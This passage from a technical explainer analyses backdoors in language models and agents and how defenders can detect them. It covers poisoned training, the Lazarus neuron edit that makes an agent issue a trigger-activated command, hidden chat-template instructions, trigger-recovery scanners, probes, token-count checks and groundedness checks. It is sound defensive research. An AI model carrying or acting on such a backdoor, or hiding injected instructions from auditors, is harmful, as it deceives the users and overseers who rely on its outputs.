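| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These percentages count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command. The measure is reasonable for an attacker who can wait, but it makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is on a single try. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>32</sup>, which reaches 92.7% when *p* is about 8%.

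The poisoned models performed no worse than clean ones on general benchmarks. The 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5%, against 58.3% for the clean model. On prompts without the trigger, they produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples.

In Hu and colleagues' tests, success rose with model size, as Paxton-Fear also found, whereas Anthropic found that size had almost no effect. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Hu and colleagues gave every model the same amount of data and required the association to survive several stages of further training, and larger models may be better at retaining it. They tested only three sizes, the largest small by current standards, so we can't tell from their results how the trend continues in larger models.

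### Editing a handful of neurons

An attacker can also change the weights directly, without training the model on poisoned text. In 2023 the company Mithril Security edited the open model GPT-J-6B to state one chosen falsehood, uploaded it to Hugging Face, and showed that its benchmark performance stayed normal.

Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, describe a much smaller edit that controls an agent. Their method, Lazarus, repurposes "dormant" neurons, those whose removal barely changes the model's predictions on ordinary text. Each edited neuron makes one token of the attacker's command more likely when the trigger is present, so a command of seven tokens takes about seven neurons. A command this short can do serious damage by downloading a long program. The trigger can be an ordinary string anywhere in the model's context, including a tool's output and, presumably,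 a document retrieved by a RAG application.

Zeng and colleagues measured success on recorded agent sessions:

| Model | Neurons edited | Sessions used to fit the edit | Success with the trigger | Mean KL without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0.0180 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0.0022 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0.0024 |

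The malicious command never appeared in the test sessions without the trigger. In the table, the edit fitted on 23 sessions failed about half the time on Qwen3.6-27B, so the results for that model don't support Zeng and colleagues' description of the larger models as "equally vulnerable". The attack also depends on the agent's software, because the command has to be in the format that software expects. One edit had 40% accuracy on a format it had not been fitted to.

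The KL values help explain why benchmarks miss the edit. By a standard inequality, the average change in the probability of any set of next tokens is at most √(KL/2). This limit is 3.3 percentage points for a KL of 0.0022 and 9.5 for a KL of 0.0180, and the real changes may be much smaller. The edited Qwen model scored close to the original on AIME, a mathematics competition, and Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work.

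Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, found the method's central idea on its own in February 2026. Microsoft has seen no attacker use the method, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026).

### Comparing the weights with the original

Someone who has both the weights and a reference copy can subtract one from the other. If the model is supposed to be an exact copy, any difference matters, and comparing file digests is enough to detect one. But many people run a fine-tuned or compressed version, in which most weights legitimately differ from the original. They need to check whether the differences are consistent with the declared fine-tuning or compression.

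In Lazarus, an implanted neuron changes a few groups of weights by a lot, while fine-tuning and compression change many weights by small amounts. Zeng and colleagues therefore advise model hubs to compare every upload with the base model that its publisher declares. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires this comparison.

The comparison is much less useful against a backdoor added by fine-tuning. A merged LoRA adapter leaves a recognisable trace, at least until compression obscures it, because the difference *W′* − *W* = *BA* has a low rank (its rows are all combinations of a few patterns). But adapters without a backdoor leave the same trace. If a publisher declares that a model has received extra training on customer-service conversations, the comparison can confirm the extra training but not what data was used.

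In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. These models all differ from their originals by design, so a difference alone doesn't reveal whether the uploader added something else.

If the original is itself poisoned, as in the experiments of Hu and colleagues, a perfect match does not show that the model is safe, because the reference copy would contain the same backdoor.

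### Searching for suspicious neurons without a reference

Zeng and colleagues also had AI agents build a detector that examines the weights without a clean copy to compare against. It flagged 91.4% of the edited test models and 9.7% of the unedited ones.

That false-positive rate is too high for scanning a public hub. Suppose one model in 1,000 has such an edit and the hub scans 100,000 models. The detector would find about 91 of the 100 edited models and wrongly flag about 9,690 others, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. The detector is better suited to a company that is about to deploy one model and can investigate an alarm. Even then, a clean result reduces the probability of a Lazarus edit by a factor of about ten and does not rule out other kinds of backdoor.

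Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at Exabeam, objected in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft's announcement recommended AI auditors without giving detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. The paper does give both rates. Kirkwood also objected that catching experimental edits doesn't establish that the detector would catch an attacker who designs around it. This is harder to answer, because a detector trained to recognise one method's traces may well fail once attackers know what those traces are.

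### Reconstructing the trigger

A scanner could instead try to find the trigger and show that it works, but it can't try every possible phrase. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token triggers and more than 10<sup>22</sup> five-token triggers.

Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, found a way to shorten the list. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

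1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, with 510 different sampling configurations. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. It collects strings that recur across the outputs.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and scores their effect on the model.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers drastically.

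The score in the third step combines three measurements. For a candidate *c*, averaged over a few test prompts, it is

*L*(*c*) = *γL*<sub>attention</sub> + *δL*<sub>entropy</sub> + *ζL*<sub>divergence</sub>

where *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* are fixed weightings and a lower score is more suspicious. The first term measures how much the model draws on the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. This is low for real triggers, which backdoored models seem to process almost separately. The second is the entropy of the output, a measure of how uncertain the next token is. It collapses when a trigger forces a fixed answer. The third measures how probable the model's normal answer remains, and a working trigger makes that answer unlikely.

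The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because a partial match can also activate the backdoor. In one small model, a single token from a longer trigger did so about half the time. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) contrasts this with software backdoors, which usually need an exact input.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 models trained to produce the fixed sentence from *Sleeper Agents*, and five of six trained to write insecure code. On four groups of the fixed-sentence models, they compared it with two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan:

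| Model | Backdoored versions | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT's percentages don't match whole numbers of models out of six or twelve, so its test set may have differed slightly. ICLScan had to be given the backdoor's target behaviour to detect anything, so its lower scores are worse than they look.

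The new scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still flag none of 13 about 5% of the time.

The choice of backdoors matters more, because 41 of the 47 had a fixed output, which is the easiest kind to recognise. The test missed the sixth insecure-code model because the trigger never appeared among the recurring strings. Bullwinkel and colleagues also note that their study largely leaves out triggers that depend on context, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger. Kaplan's backdoor, which is triggered by a topic and produces a different email each time, would probably be much harder to find than a fixed sentence. Lazarus might defeat the first step altogether, because it can plant a command without giving the model any poisoned examples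 to memorise.

An organisation that adapts a downloaded model should scan the adapted version as well as the original, because a backdoor may have little effect until the model is adapted. The backdoors of Hu and colleagues had little effect straight after pretraining, before the model had learned the conversation format, and emerged during the clean fine-tuning that followed. A scan of the base model's behaviour could easily miss them. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports an extreme version in image models, an attack called BadBone. Its success rate was 0.10% before the customer adapted the model and close to 99% afterwards. Two well-known scanners, Neural Cleanse and ABS, classified all six poisoned models as clean.

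### Reading the activations while the model runs

Weights stay the same from one request to the next, but the numbers that the model computes with them, called activations, depend on the prompt. A probe is a simple classifier that takes these activations as its input. In the linear case it computes a score

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

from the activations *h* at some layer, and raises an alarm if *s* exceeds a threshold. Training the probe means choosing the direction *w* and the constant *b*.

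In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple probes could accurately distinguish a sleeper agent's malicious responses from its normal ones. This suggested that a probe could detect an active backdoor without anyone knowing its trigger. But as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, a probe used to scan a model before deployment has the same weakness as a benchmark, because it needs prompts that activate the backdoor. Probes are more useful to an operator for monitoring live requests, where the attacker or an unlucky user supplies the trigger.

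A probe may raise an alarm because it recognises a phrase or its surroundings. That doesn't show that the model has a backdoor, since a clean model's activations also reflect what it reads. Zeng and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell agent sessions with a trigger from sessions without one, and the classifiers often succeeded on new tasks. They did better than chance even when the text stopped before the trigger, so they had partly learned what kind of session it was.

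Harabor and colleagues (November 2026) tried to use such a direction to switch backdoors off. In 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters, they pushed activations along a direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's probe work. This worked no better than pushing them in random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who already knew the trigger could just filter it out. The results suggest that the direction that separates good from bad responses isn't necessarily the one that causes them. A probe might still detect a behaviour even if pushing activations along its direction doesn't suppress it.

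*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* tried to use activations to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. It searched for changes to the activations that would produce the bad behaviour, then tried to interpret those changes. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Can a backdoor be undetectable in principle?

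Kaplan cites a 2022 result by Goldwasser and colleagues and concludes that a backdoor "may not be findable even in principle". The result consists of two main theorems about classifiers. They have different assumptions, and only one applies fairly directly to language models.

The first concerns black-box access, where the tester can send inputs and see outputs but not the weights. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. An attacker could modify a normal classifier so that its output changes whenever the input contains a valid signature. To see any difference between the modified classifier and the original, a tester would have to forge a signature, which no efficient method can do if the scheme is secure. The same argument should work for a language model behind an API, since a signature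 can be written as text. No practical number of test questions would then expose the backdoor, however the tester chose them.

Anyone who could read the model's code and weights would find that signature check, so the first theorem doesn't rule out detection by inspection. The second theorem covers white-box access, where the tester can see everything, but for much simpler models. The first layer of these models consists of fixed random numbers, and training adjusts only what comes after. The attacker draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains a hidden pattern, then trains the rest as usual. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, for which no efficient method is known. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a simple neural network, under a different assumption.

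Language models don't have this structure, because their developers train all the layers, and the proof doesn't cover what training would do to the hidden pattern. The white-box theorem is therefore a warning about what may be possible, and Kaplan's "in principle" claims more than the theorem proves. In 2024, Draguns and colleagues used cryptographic circuits to build backdoors into transformers, the type of network that most language models use. A defender with the full weights could not work out an input that would activate the backdoor. This is weaker than undetectability, since the defender might still notice the circuit.

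In 2024, Goldwasser and other colleagues responded to the original problem with methods that remove a backdoor without first detecting it. Their proofs require the correct answers to follow a simple mathematical pattern, such as a nearly linear function, and answers to questions about a refund policy don't follow one.

Advances in cryptanalysis would affect the two theorems differently. The first needs only some secure signature scheme, so breaking a particular scheme would expose backdoors built with it but would not invalidate the theorem. The second relies on the hardness of specific problems, including continuous learning with errors, which is hard if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. An efficient algorithm for continuous learning with errors would invalidate the proof that uses it, but weaknesses in cryptography that doesn't rely on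 lattices would not.

Neither theorem prevents a comparison with the original. "Undetectable" here means that the backdoored model is indistinguishable from one that an honest developer might have trained, but it can still differ from the one the developer did train. If someone changes the weights after release, comparing them with a reference copy reveals the change, even when nobody can work out what it does. This doesn't help if the developer planted the backdoor, because there is no clean copy to compare with.

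## Why the API response does not reveal the change

Comparing a model with a reference copy requires the model's files, and an API consumer has only the response. Besides the answer, the response includes a model name, token counts and other details. Of these, the number of input tokens is the most useful for detecting tampering, but it can help reveal only a rewritten template, not replaced weights.

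### The response, field by field

Most model servers offer a response format that imitates OpenAI's. Ollama also has a format of its own, with slightly different fields.

| Field | Who or what sets it | Does the template affect it? | Do the weights affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name | The operator or the request | No | No |
| Response ID and time | The server | No | No |
| Text and tool calls | The model and the sampler | Yes, through the prompt | Yes |
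| Finish reason | The server, from how the answer ended | Only through the answer | Only through the answer |
| Input tokens | The server, from the rendered prompt | Yes, directly | No |
| Output tokens | The server, from the answer | Only through the answer | Only through the answer |
| Log probabilities | The server, from the model's scores | Yes, through the prompt | Yes |
| Backend fingerprint | The server software or the operator | Normally not | Normally not |
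| Durations (Ollama's own format) | The server's clock | Slightly | Slightly |

The model name is the least informative field because the operator can choose any name. For tools that expect a Claude model, Ollama recommends copying a local model, such as Qwen3-Coder, under the name "claude-3-5-sonnet".

The finish reason is "stop" if the model ended its answer naturally, "length" if it reached the token limit, and "tool_calls" if it called a tool. A planted instruction could cause more "length" results by making answers longer, but so could harder questions.

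OpenAI describes the backend fingerprint as representing the configuration that the model runs with. Despite its name, it was never a digest of the model. In *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports two different fingerprints from four calls to the same GPT-3.5 model. OpenAI has now deprecated the fingerprint, along with the seed setting that developers were supposed to use with it.

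vLLM's *fingerprint* describes a default value for the field that combines the server's version with eight characters of a configuration hash. The hash covers the model's identity and quantization settings, among other things. But the operator can substitute any text or leave the field empty. vLLM also computes the value only when the server starts, so replacing an adapter later would not change it.

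The hash probably misses a changed template as well. According to vLLM, the part of the hash that covers attention settings includes only what shapes the computation after the tokens enter the model. The template is applied before that point. If the other components follow the same rule, new weights under the old path would not change the hash either, because the structure of the computation stays the same. In llama.cpp, the fingerprint identifies the build of the server software. Ollama's code has used the fixed string "fp_ollama" for every model.

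A longer prompt increases the durations Ollama reports, but so do many other things, such as a busy machine. In the example from Ollama's *Usage*, the server processed 11 input tokens in 13 milliseconds and generated 18 output tokens in 52 milliseconds. A separate field gives the time spent loading the model, which could rise after someone replaces the model. But long loading times are routine, because by default the server unloads a model after five idle minutes.

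### Why ordinary answers carry no evidence

The template backdoor of Fogel and colleagues changes the rendered prompt only when the trigger is present, so no test of untriggered answers can detect it.

Let *T* be the original template and *T′* the changed one. The tokenizer *E*, the weights *θ* and the sampling settings *σ* are the same in both cases. For a list of messages *m*, the two servers draw their answers from the distributions

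*D*(*y*) = *P<sub>θ,σ</sub>*(*y* | *E*(*T*(*m*)))

*D′*(*y*) = *P<sub>θ,σ</sub>*(*y* | *E*(*T′*(*m*)))

Without the trigger, *T′*(*m*) = *T*(*m*), so *D′* = *D*.

A test is any procedure that looks at an answer and decides whether to raise an alarm. If *a*(*y*) is the probability that it raises one after answer *y*, then

Pr(alarm | *T′*) = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *a*(*y*) *D′*(*y*) = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *a*(*y*) *D*(*y*) = Pr(alarm | *T*)

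The detection rate therefore equals the false-alarm rate. A test that catches 90% of changed templates also flags 90% of intact ones. If half of all servers had a changed template, the test would be right half the time.

Asking more questions doesn't help. The first answer has the same distribution on both servers, so a second question based on that answer does too, and so on for any number of questions. The log probabilities, finish reason and token counts also have the same distribution, since the server computes them from the same prompt and answer. Timing can differ slightly because the changed template has to search the message for a phrase, but that search should take microseconds and would be lost in the normal variation of a response that takes many milliseconds.

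A tester can detect the change only by sending the trigger phrase. If the phrase turns up in one message in a million, 10,000 test messages have about a 1% chance of including it. Even if one does, the tester still has to recognise that one of the 10,000 answers was wrong for an unusual reason.

The argument applies only when the prompts and weights are identical. It doesn't cover the NemoClaw attack or BadTemplate, which add their text to the prompt without needing a trigger, or changed weights, which usually shift the probabilities a little. A statistical test could detect these differences, although it may need many samples.

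### Comparing token counts

The input token count gives a client a way to check the template on requests that do contain the trigger. The server reports

*N* = |*E*(*T*(*m*))|

which is the length of the rendered prompt in tokens. A client with a reference copy of the template and tokenizer can render the same messages, count the tokens itself and calculate the gap:

*g* = *N*<sub>reported</sub> − *N*<sub>reference</sub>

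The count involves no random sampling, so one request is enough, and the client can limit the answer to one token to save money.

Suppose the refund assistant renders its system message, the policy passages and the employee's question with the reference template and counts 1,200 tokens. The server reports 1,238. The gap of 38 tokens corresponds to a little under 30 words of English, which is enough for a hidden instruction about refunds. It could also be something harmless. To find out more, the developer can vary the request and see how the gap changes:

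| Gap | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| 38 on every request | A fixed text that the server adds once per request |
| 38 with one system message, 76 with two, none without | A text attached to each system message |
| 38 at 1,200 tokens, about 76 at 2,400 | A different tokenizer, or a count inflated by a percentage |
| A few tokens more for each extra message | Different role markers, perhaps because the reference belongs to another model |
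| None on most requests, 38 on a few | A text that the template adds only under some condition |

A constant gap can have a harmful cause. BadTemplate would produce one, because its rule is in every prompt. But a constant gap is easier to investigate, since the developer can reproduce it with any message.

Once the developer has ruled out the ordinary conditions, a gap on only some requests should worry them more, because a template triggered by a phrase produces this pattern. Suppose the gap appears when an employee asks about a kettle but not when the same employee asks about a toaster. The developer can resend the kettle request with half of its text removed and keep whichever half still produces the gap. About ten rounds narrow 1,200 tokens down to a phrase. If a cut splits the phrase, the gap disappears from both halves, and the developer has to cut somewhere else.

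This check works best on live traffic. A test suite will probably never contain the trigger, but real requests may, since the attacker presumably chose a phrase that someone would eventually use. If the application records the gap for every request, the first triggered request will stand out, even if the answer looks plausible. An application that already stores the reported counts for billing only has to add the reference count.

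### Innocent reasons for a gap

The most common mistake is to count the tokens in the messages instead of those in the rendered prompt. In the OpenAI forum thread *Discrepancy in Token Counts Between tiktoken and API Usage for o4-mini/gpt-4o-mini*, a developer's two messages contained seven tokens of text, but the API reported 17.

Another developer explained the difference by experiment. A request with two messages of nine and ten tokens came to 30 on GPT-4.1 mini. Removing the first message lowered the count by 13, and removing the second lowered it by 14, so each message added four tokens beyond its text. The remaining three tokens were the opening of the assistant's turn. Apparently the same request came to 29 on o4-mini, an overhead of ten tokens instead of eleven. An overhead of ten also accounts exactly for the first developer's 17, so even two models from one company can need different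 reference counts.

Developers can use the same method when the provider publishes no template. They can measure the overhead once, store the result and measure again later. If the overhead has risen from 11 tokens to 49, somebody has added 38 tokens to the prompt, but the developer doesn't know who or why. A baseline measured after the tampering would already include the added text.

Tool descriptions in the prompt also often cause the gap, so the reference count has to include the same descriptions in the same format. Repeating the request without tools shows whether they account for it.

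Caching can also affect the count. To save time, a server may keep the results for a prompt it has already processed, and some servers have left those cached tokens out of the count. According to an old edition of Ollama's *OpenAI compatibility* guide, the reported input count was zero whenever the prompt came from the cache, which would be a gap of −1,200 in the refund example. Ollama's current chat format has separate fields for the total number of prompt tokens and the number that came from the cache. OpenAI's format makes the same distinction.

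The cached count can be a weak clue. Caches generally reuse a prompt only up to the point where it first differs from an earlier one. Fogel and colleagues' template puts its payload at the start, so the first triggered request would share almost nothing with earlier ones, and its cached count should fall to nearly zero. But the count also drops this way whenever a cache entry expires.

Providers may also add text openly, such as safety rules or the current date. If a provider discloses the exact wording, the client can include it in the reference count. Without the wording, the client can't tell a 38-token safety notice from a 38-token attack. Images and audio also count as input tokens, though OpenAI lists them separately. A constant gap of one token often means only that either the server or the client, but not both, adds a token to mark the start of the text. Some counts are approximate,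 as Ollama says of those from its Anthropic-compatible API.

On an Ollama server, the client may be able to avoid tokenizer differences by letting the server do both counts. An older edition of Ollama's API guide describes a raw mode, in which the server sends a prompt to the model without applying any template. The client renders the messages with its reference template, submits the result in raw mode and records the token count. It then sends the same messages normally and compares the two counts. Both come from the same tokenizer, so apart from a possible start token, any difference comes from how the server built the prompt.

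### What the count misses

Changed weights leave no gap, because the server counts the prompt's tokens before it uses the weights. BadSeek's hidden instruction, for example, adds no tokens to the prompt. A template that replaces part of the prompt with text of the same token length also leaves no gap. A gap of zero therefore shows only that the two prompts have the same number of tokens.

The client also depends on the server to report the count truthfully. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in billing, where providers have an incentive to report too many tokens. It tested attacks on three systems for auditing reported token counts. One of them, CoIn, audits the hidden reasoning that many models produce before they answer. The provider submits the reasoning in blocks of 256 tokens, and the auditor checks whether sampled blocks fit together and suit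 the answer. A provider could submit the same genuine blocks several times, which raised the count by 1,469% on average without detection. That would turn a $100 bill into about $1,569. When users could see the full reasoning, the provider could still over-report by 50.85%, because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way.

Those figures are for output tokens. The input count is easier to check because the client wrote most of the input. But an operator hiding a planted instruction has to underreport tokens, not overreport them. In the example, the operator would report 1,200 tokens instead of 1,238 and lose a negligible amount of revenue. Hoque and colleagues conclude that an audit is unreliable if its evidence comes from the party being audited, and their conclusion applies equally here.

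How far a client can trust the token count therefore depends on who the attacker is. Someone who uploads a model file with a poisoned template doesn't control the server software that downloaders run. That software will count the extra tokens correctly, because it counts whatever the template produces. The count also stays correct after the NemoClaw attack, which changed a model through Ollama's own API without changing the Ollama program. But a dishonest provider, an intruder who can replace the server software, or a relay that edits responses on their way to the client can report any number.

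### Is the template really invisible?

Itach and Luz write that the template is "invisible to API consumers", that the client has no control over it, and that the model's name, size, metadata and capabilities appear unchanged after the attack. These statements are true for an application that uses only inference endpoints, which generate answers. But Ollama also has management endpoints, which list, describe, create and delete models.

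| Ollama endpoint | Type | Template | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| /api/chat, /api/generate, /v1/chat/completions | Inference | No | No |
| /api/show | Management | Yes, with its source | No |
| /api/tags | Management | No | Yes, with size and date |

A client that reads the template from /api/show should first check the field that gives the template's source. If a built-in renderer produces the prompt, comparing the packaged template with a reference copy does not verify the prompt. If Ollama gives the source as the template embedded in the GGUF file, the client should compare that template with the reference copy.

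The other endpoint, /api/tags, gives a quicker check through the model's digest, which Ollama's *List models* defines as a SHA-256 identifier of the model's contents. *List models* does not state that a new template changes the digest, but Ollama stores the template as part of the model, so rewriting the template should change the digest. An operator can confirm this by copying a model, adding a word to the copy's template and comparing the two digests.

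The size and date should change as well. The example model in that documentation occupies 3,338,801,804 bytes, and a hidden instruction of 150 characters would add about 150 more. A display that rounds to 3.3 GB would not show the difference, but a program that compares the exact numbers would detect it. Itach and Luz are therefore right that a person is unlikely to notice the change, but wrong if they mean that the metadata stays the same.

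The digest can miss changes too. If a built-in renderer produces the prompt, an update to Ollama could change the prompt without changing the model, so it makes sense to record Ollama's version with the digest. Ollama also lists models that run on another machine, with that machine's address. For those models, a digest on the local server presumably doesn't cover what the remote machine has loaded.

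Similarly, clients can have some control over the template, despite the claim that they have none. Besides raw mode, the older Ollama guide describes a setting that lets a request to /api/generate replace the stored template with its own. An application that used either would bypass a poisoned template. Few do, because they would have to handle every model's format themselves, and avoiding that work is the main reason to use a chat endpoint.

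On other servers, too, what an application can see of the template depends on the configuration. In llama.cpp, the endpoint that returns the template requires no API key and is read-only by default, according to the notes to *server : add system_fingerprint to chat/completion (#10917)*, a 2024 change to the server. The vLLM project warns that its server's API key protects only certain paths, such as those under /v1, and that many other sensitive endpoints are open to anyone who can reach the server. Commercial providers of closed models typically expose neither the template nor a digest.

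An operator can let applications check the template themselves by putting a proxy in front of the Ollama server. The proxy lets applications request answers, template text and digests but blocks every endpoint that creates, copies or deletes models. This restriction is needed because on a default Ollama server, a client that can read the template can also rewrite it. The check works only if the applications can trust the proxy and the server behind it.

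## What a RAG application can notice

Unlike other API consumers, a RAG application can check an answer against the passages it should come from, because the application supplied them. If the policy allows a full refund within 30 days and the assistant tells an employee 60 days, a program can in principle catch the contradiction without access to the model's files. Finding the cause is harder, because a changed model, a bad document and an ordinary mistake can all produce the same wrong answer.

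### What the logs record

Developers often record each request as a trace, a timed list of steps. A full trace of the kettle question would contain the question, the search query, the passages found, the messages sent to the model and the answer. If someone has changed the model, everything in the trace except the answer is normal, because the search worked, the policy is genuine and the application assembled the right messages. A developer who reads the trace will probably conclude that the model made something up.

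A digest of the model and template would help, but the main tracing standard has no field for one. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* listed 50 current fields for generative AI in late November 2026, none of them for a model or template digest. One field holds the name of the model that responded. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires the exact name of the model used when a vendor supplies the model, but a client usually has only the name in the response, which the operator can choose freely. The closest field to a digest, in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for OpenAI client operations*, stores the backend fingerprint, which also comes from the server and often doesn't depend on the template or the weights. OpenTelemetry has moved its generative AI definitions to a separate repository and still classes them as in development, so a later version may add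 a digest.

Until then, developers can add one themselves. Arize's *OpenInference Semantic Conventions*, a rival standard, lists a general metadata field that could hold the digest. An application that can reach Ollama's list of models could store the current digest with every trace. If wrong refund answers began on a Wednesday, the developer could check whether the digest had changed on Tuesday.

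A more immediate problem is that OpenTelemetry advises tracing tools not to record instructions, messages or answers unless the developer asks for them, because they are often large and sensitive. Recording the search query and retrieved documents is also optional. Even when a developer turns document recording on, each entry needs only an identifier and a relevance score. If someone later edits a document, its identifier will lead to the new text, and nobody will be able to reconstruct what the model received. OpenTelemetry does recommend recording the input token count, but without the messages, developers can't compare it with a reference count.

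### Which checks catch which changes

Many applications also check requests and answers automatically. The table shows what the usual checks could do if the refund assistant were changed to contradict the policy, add a link to a fake refund form, leave out the warning that a refund requires a receipt, or copy out internal documents.

| Check | What it examines | Contradicted fact | Added link | Omitted warning | Leaked documents |
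|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval relevance | Question and passages | No | No | No | No |
| Input filter | Question and passages | No | No | No | Only if it recognises the trigger |
| Groundedness score | Answer and passages | Often | Sometimes | No | No, if the text is copied |
| Citation check | Citations and passages | Only if it tests whether the passage supports the claim | Yes, if links must come from the passages | No | No |
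| Output filter | Answer and fixed rules | Only with a rule for that fact | Yes, if it blocks unknown sites | Only with a rule that requires the warning | Copied text, but not always disguised text |

Retrieval checks and input filters run before the model answers, so at best they might stop a request that contains a suspicious trigger. Groundedness scoring, also called faithfulness scoring, is the most relevant check, but products define it differently. *GSAR* (2026) describes several of these products. RAGAS, a widely used toolkit, splits the answer into statements and has a language model judge what fraction of them the retrieved passages support. Vectara's HHEM is a trained classifier that labels an answer as hallucinated or not.

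The definition of a score determines what it can detect. DeepEval, another toolkit, looks for claims that contradict the passages. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), answers written with retrieved documents scored between 0.893 and 0.902 on this measure. Answers written without documents scored 0.978, because there was nothing to contradict. A fake refund link doesn't contradict the policy either, so this kind of score would probably miss it. A score like RAGAS's could count the link as unsupported, but one planted statement among ten would only lower the score to 0.9. An application that accepts anything above 0.8 would let the answer through, so checking the least supported statement is safer than checking the average.

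Omissions and copied documents pass a groundedness check for a different reason. The passages still support every sentence in the answer when the assistant leaves out the receipt requirement or copies out a confidential supplier contract that the search returned.

A grounded answer can also be false. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) distinguishes groundedness from truth because a RAG system is only meant to answer from its passages. If an attacker changes the limit in the policy document itself to 60 days, an unmodified model will repeat the false limit and get a good groundedness score.

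In the refund example, a check on numbers has to connect each number with what it applies to, for instance through a rule that rejects any full refund after day 30. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a program that extracts values from an answer and looks for exact or approximate matches in the source. A program that only looked for the number would accept "full refund within 60 days", because the retailer's policy lets employees offer store credit until day 60. A citation to the policy paragraph would also be genuine.

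### How often groundedness checks are wrong

In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors on four sets of answers. The table gives the results for a simple detector, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged each answer against its source. The share of bad answers and the false-alarm rate are calculated from the paper's reported precision, recall and accuracy.

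| Test set | Share of bad answers | Bad answers caught | Good answers flagged | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 50% | 87% | 24% | 78% |
| RAGTruth | 18% | 86% | 20% | 48% |
| Dolly | 43% | 66% | 27% | 65% |
| TRIVIA+ | 35% | 82% | 29% | 60% |

The judge flagged a smaller share of good answers on RAGTruth than on any other set, but more than half of its alarms there were false because RAGTruth contains few bad answers. In a live application where bad answers are rarer, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

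HaluEval is the closest of the four to an attack, because its wrong answers came from a model told to write them, much as the hidden instruction of Fogel and colleagues told a model to do. A detector fine-tuned on HaluEval examples caught 99.3% of the wrong answers with almost no false alarms. A defender won't have training examples of the attacker's falsehoods, so they shouldn't expect the same result. The untrained judge caught about as many bad answers on HaluEval as on RAGTruth, where the errors arose naturally.

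Other evaluations found similar limits. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports the balanced accuracy of two checkers on a collection of annotated datasets. This is the average of the shares of good and bad claims that a checker classifies correctly, so guessing scores 50%. MiniCheck-7B averaged 77.4% and Qwen3-32B 77.6%. They reached 84.0% and 85.9% on RAGTruth but only about 60% on questions for experts. *Deepchecks* (2026) compares a vendor's own scorer with two rivals by the probability that each ranks a random grounded answer above a random ungrounded one. The vendor's scorer achieved 0.84 to 0.92, RAGAS 0.65 to 0.83 and LangSmith 0.63 to 0.78, but a vendor's comparison may favour its own product.

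Long sources make the task harder. On TRIVIA+, the judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.72 for sources of 1,000 to 5,000 characters to 0.62 for longer ones. The fine-tuned detector's score fell from 0.70 to 0.50. A few retrieved passages can easily exceed 5,000 characters. Newer models may well be better judges than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2024, but a team needs human labels to find out. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues also tested a version of the judge whose prompt included three examples of answers it had misclassified. Its F1 was 0.69 against human labels, but 0.93 against labels from a language model, apparently the same judge without the examples.

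Even an inaccurate checker can expose a backdoor if its alarms cluster. Suppose the refund assistant gives 10,000 answers a week, and a trigger makes ten of them contradict the policy. At the RAGTruth rates, the checker would catch eight or nine of the ten and also flag about 2,000 good answers. Reading those alarms in random order would not reveal the backdoor. But suppose the ten bad answers were the only ones about kettles. Ten good answers would produce about two false alarms on average, and the chance of eight or more is about 1 in 13,000 if false alarms are independent. They may not be, since a checker could misread the same awkward paragraph every time, so a cluster is a reason to investigate kettle questions but doesn't prove tampering.

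### Models that leak the documents they receive

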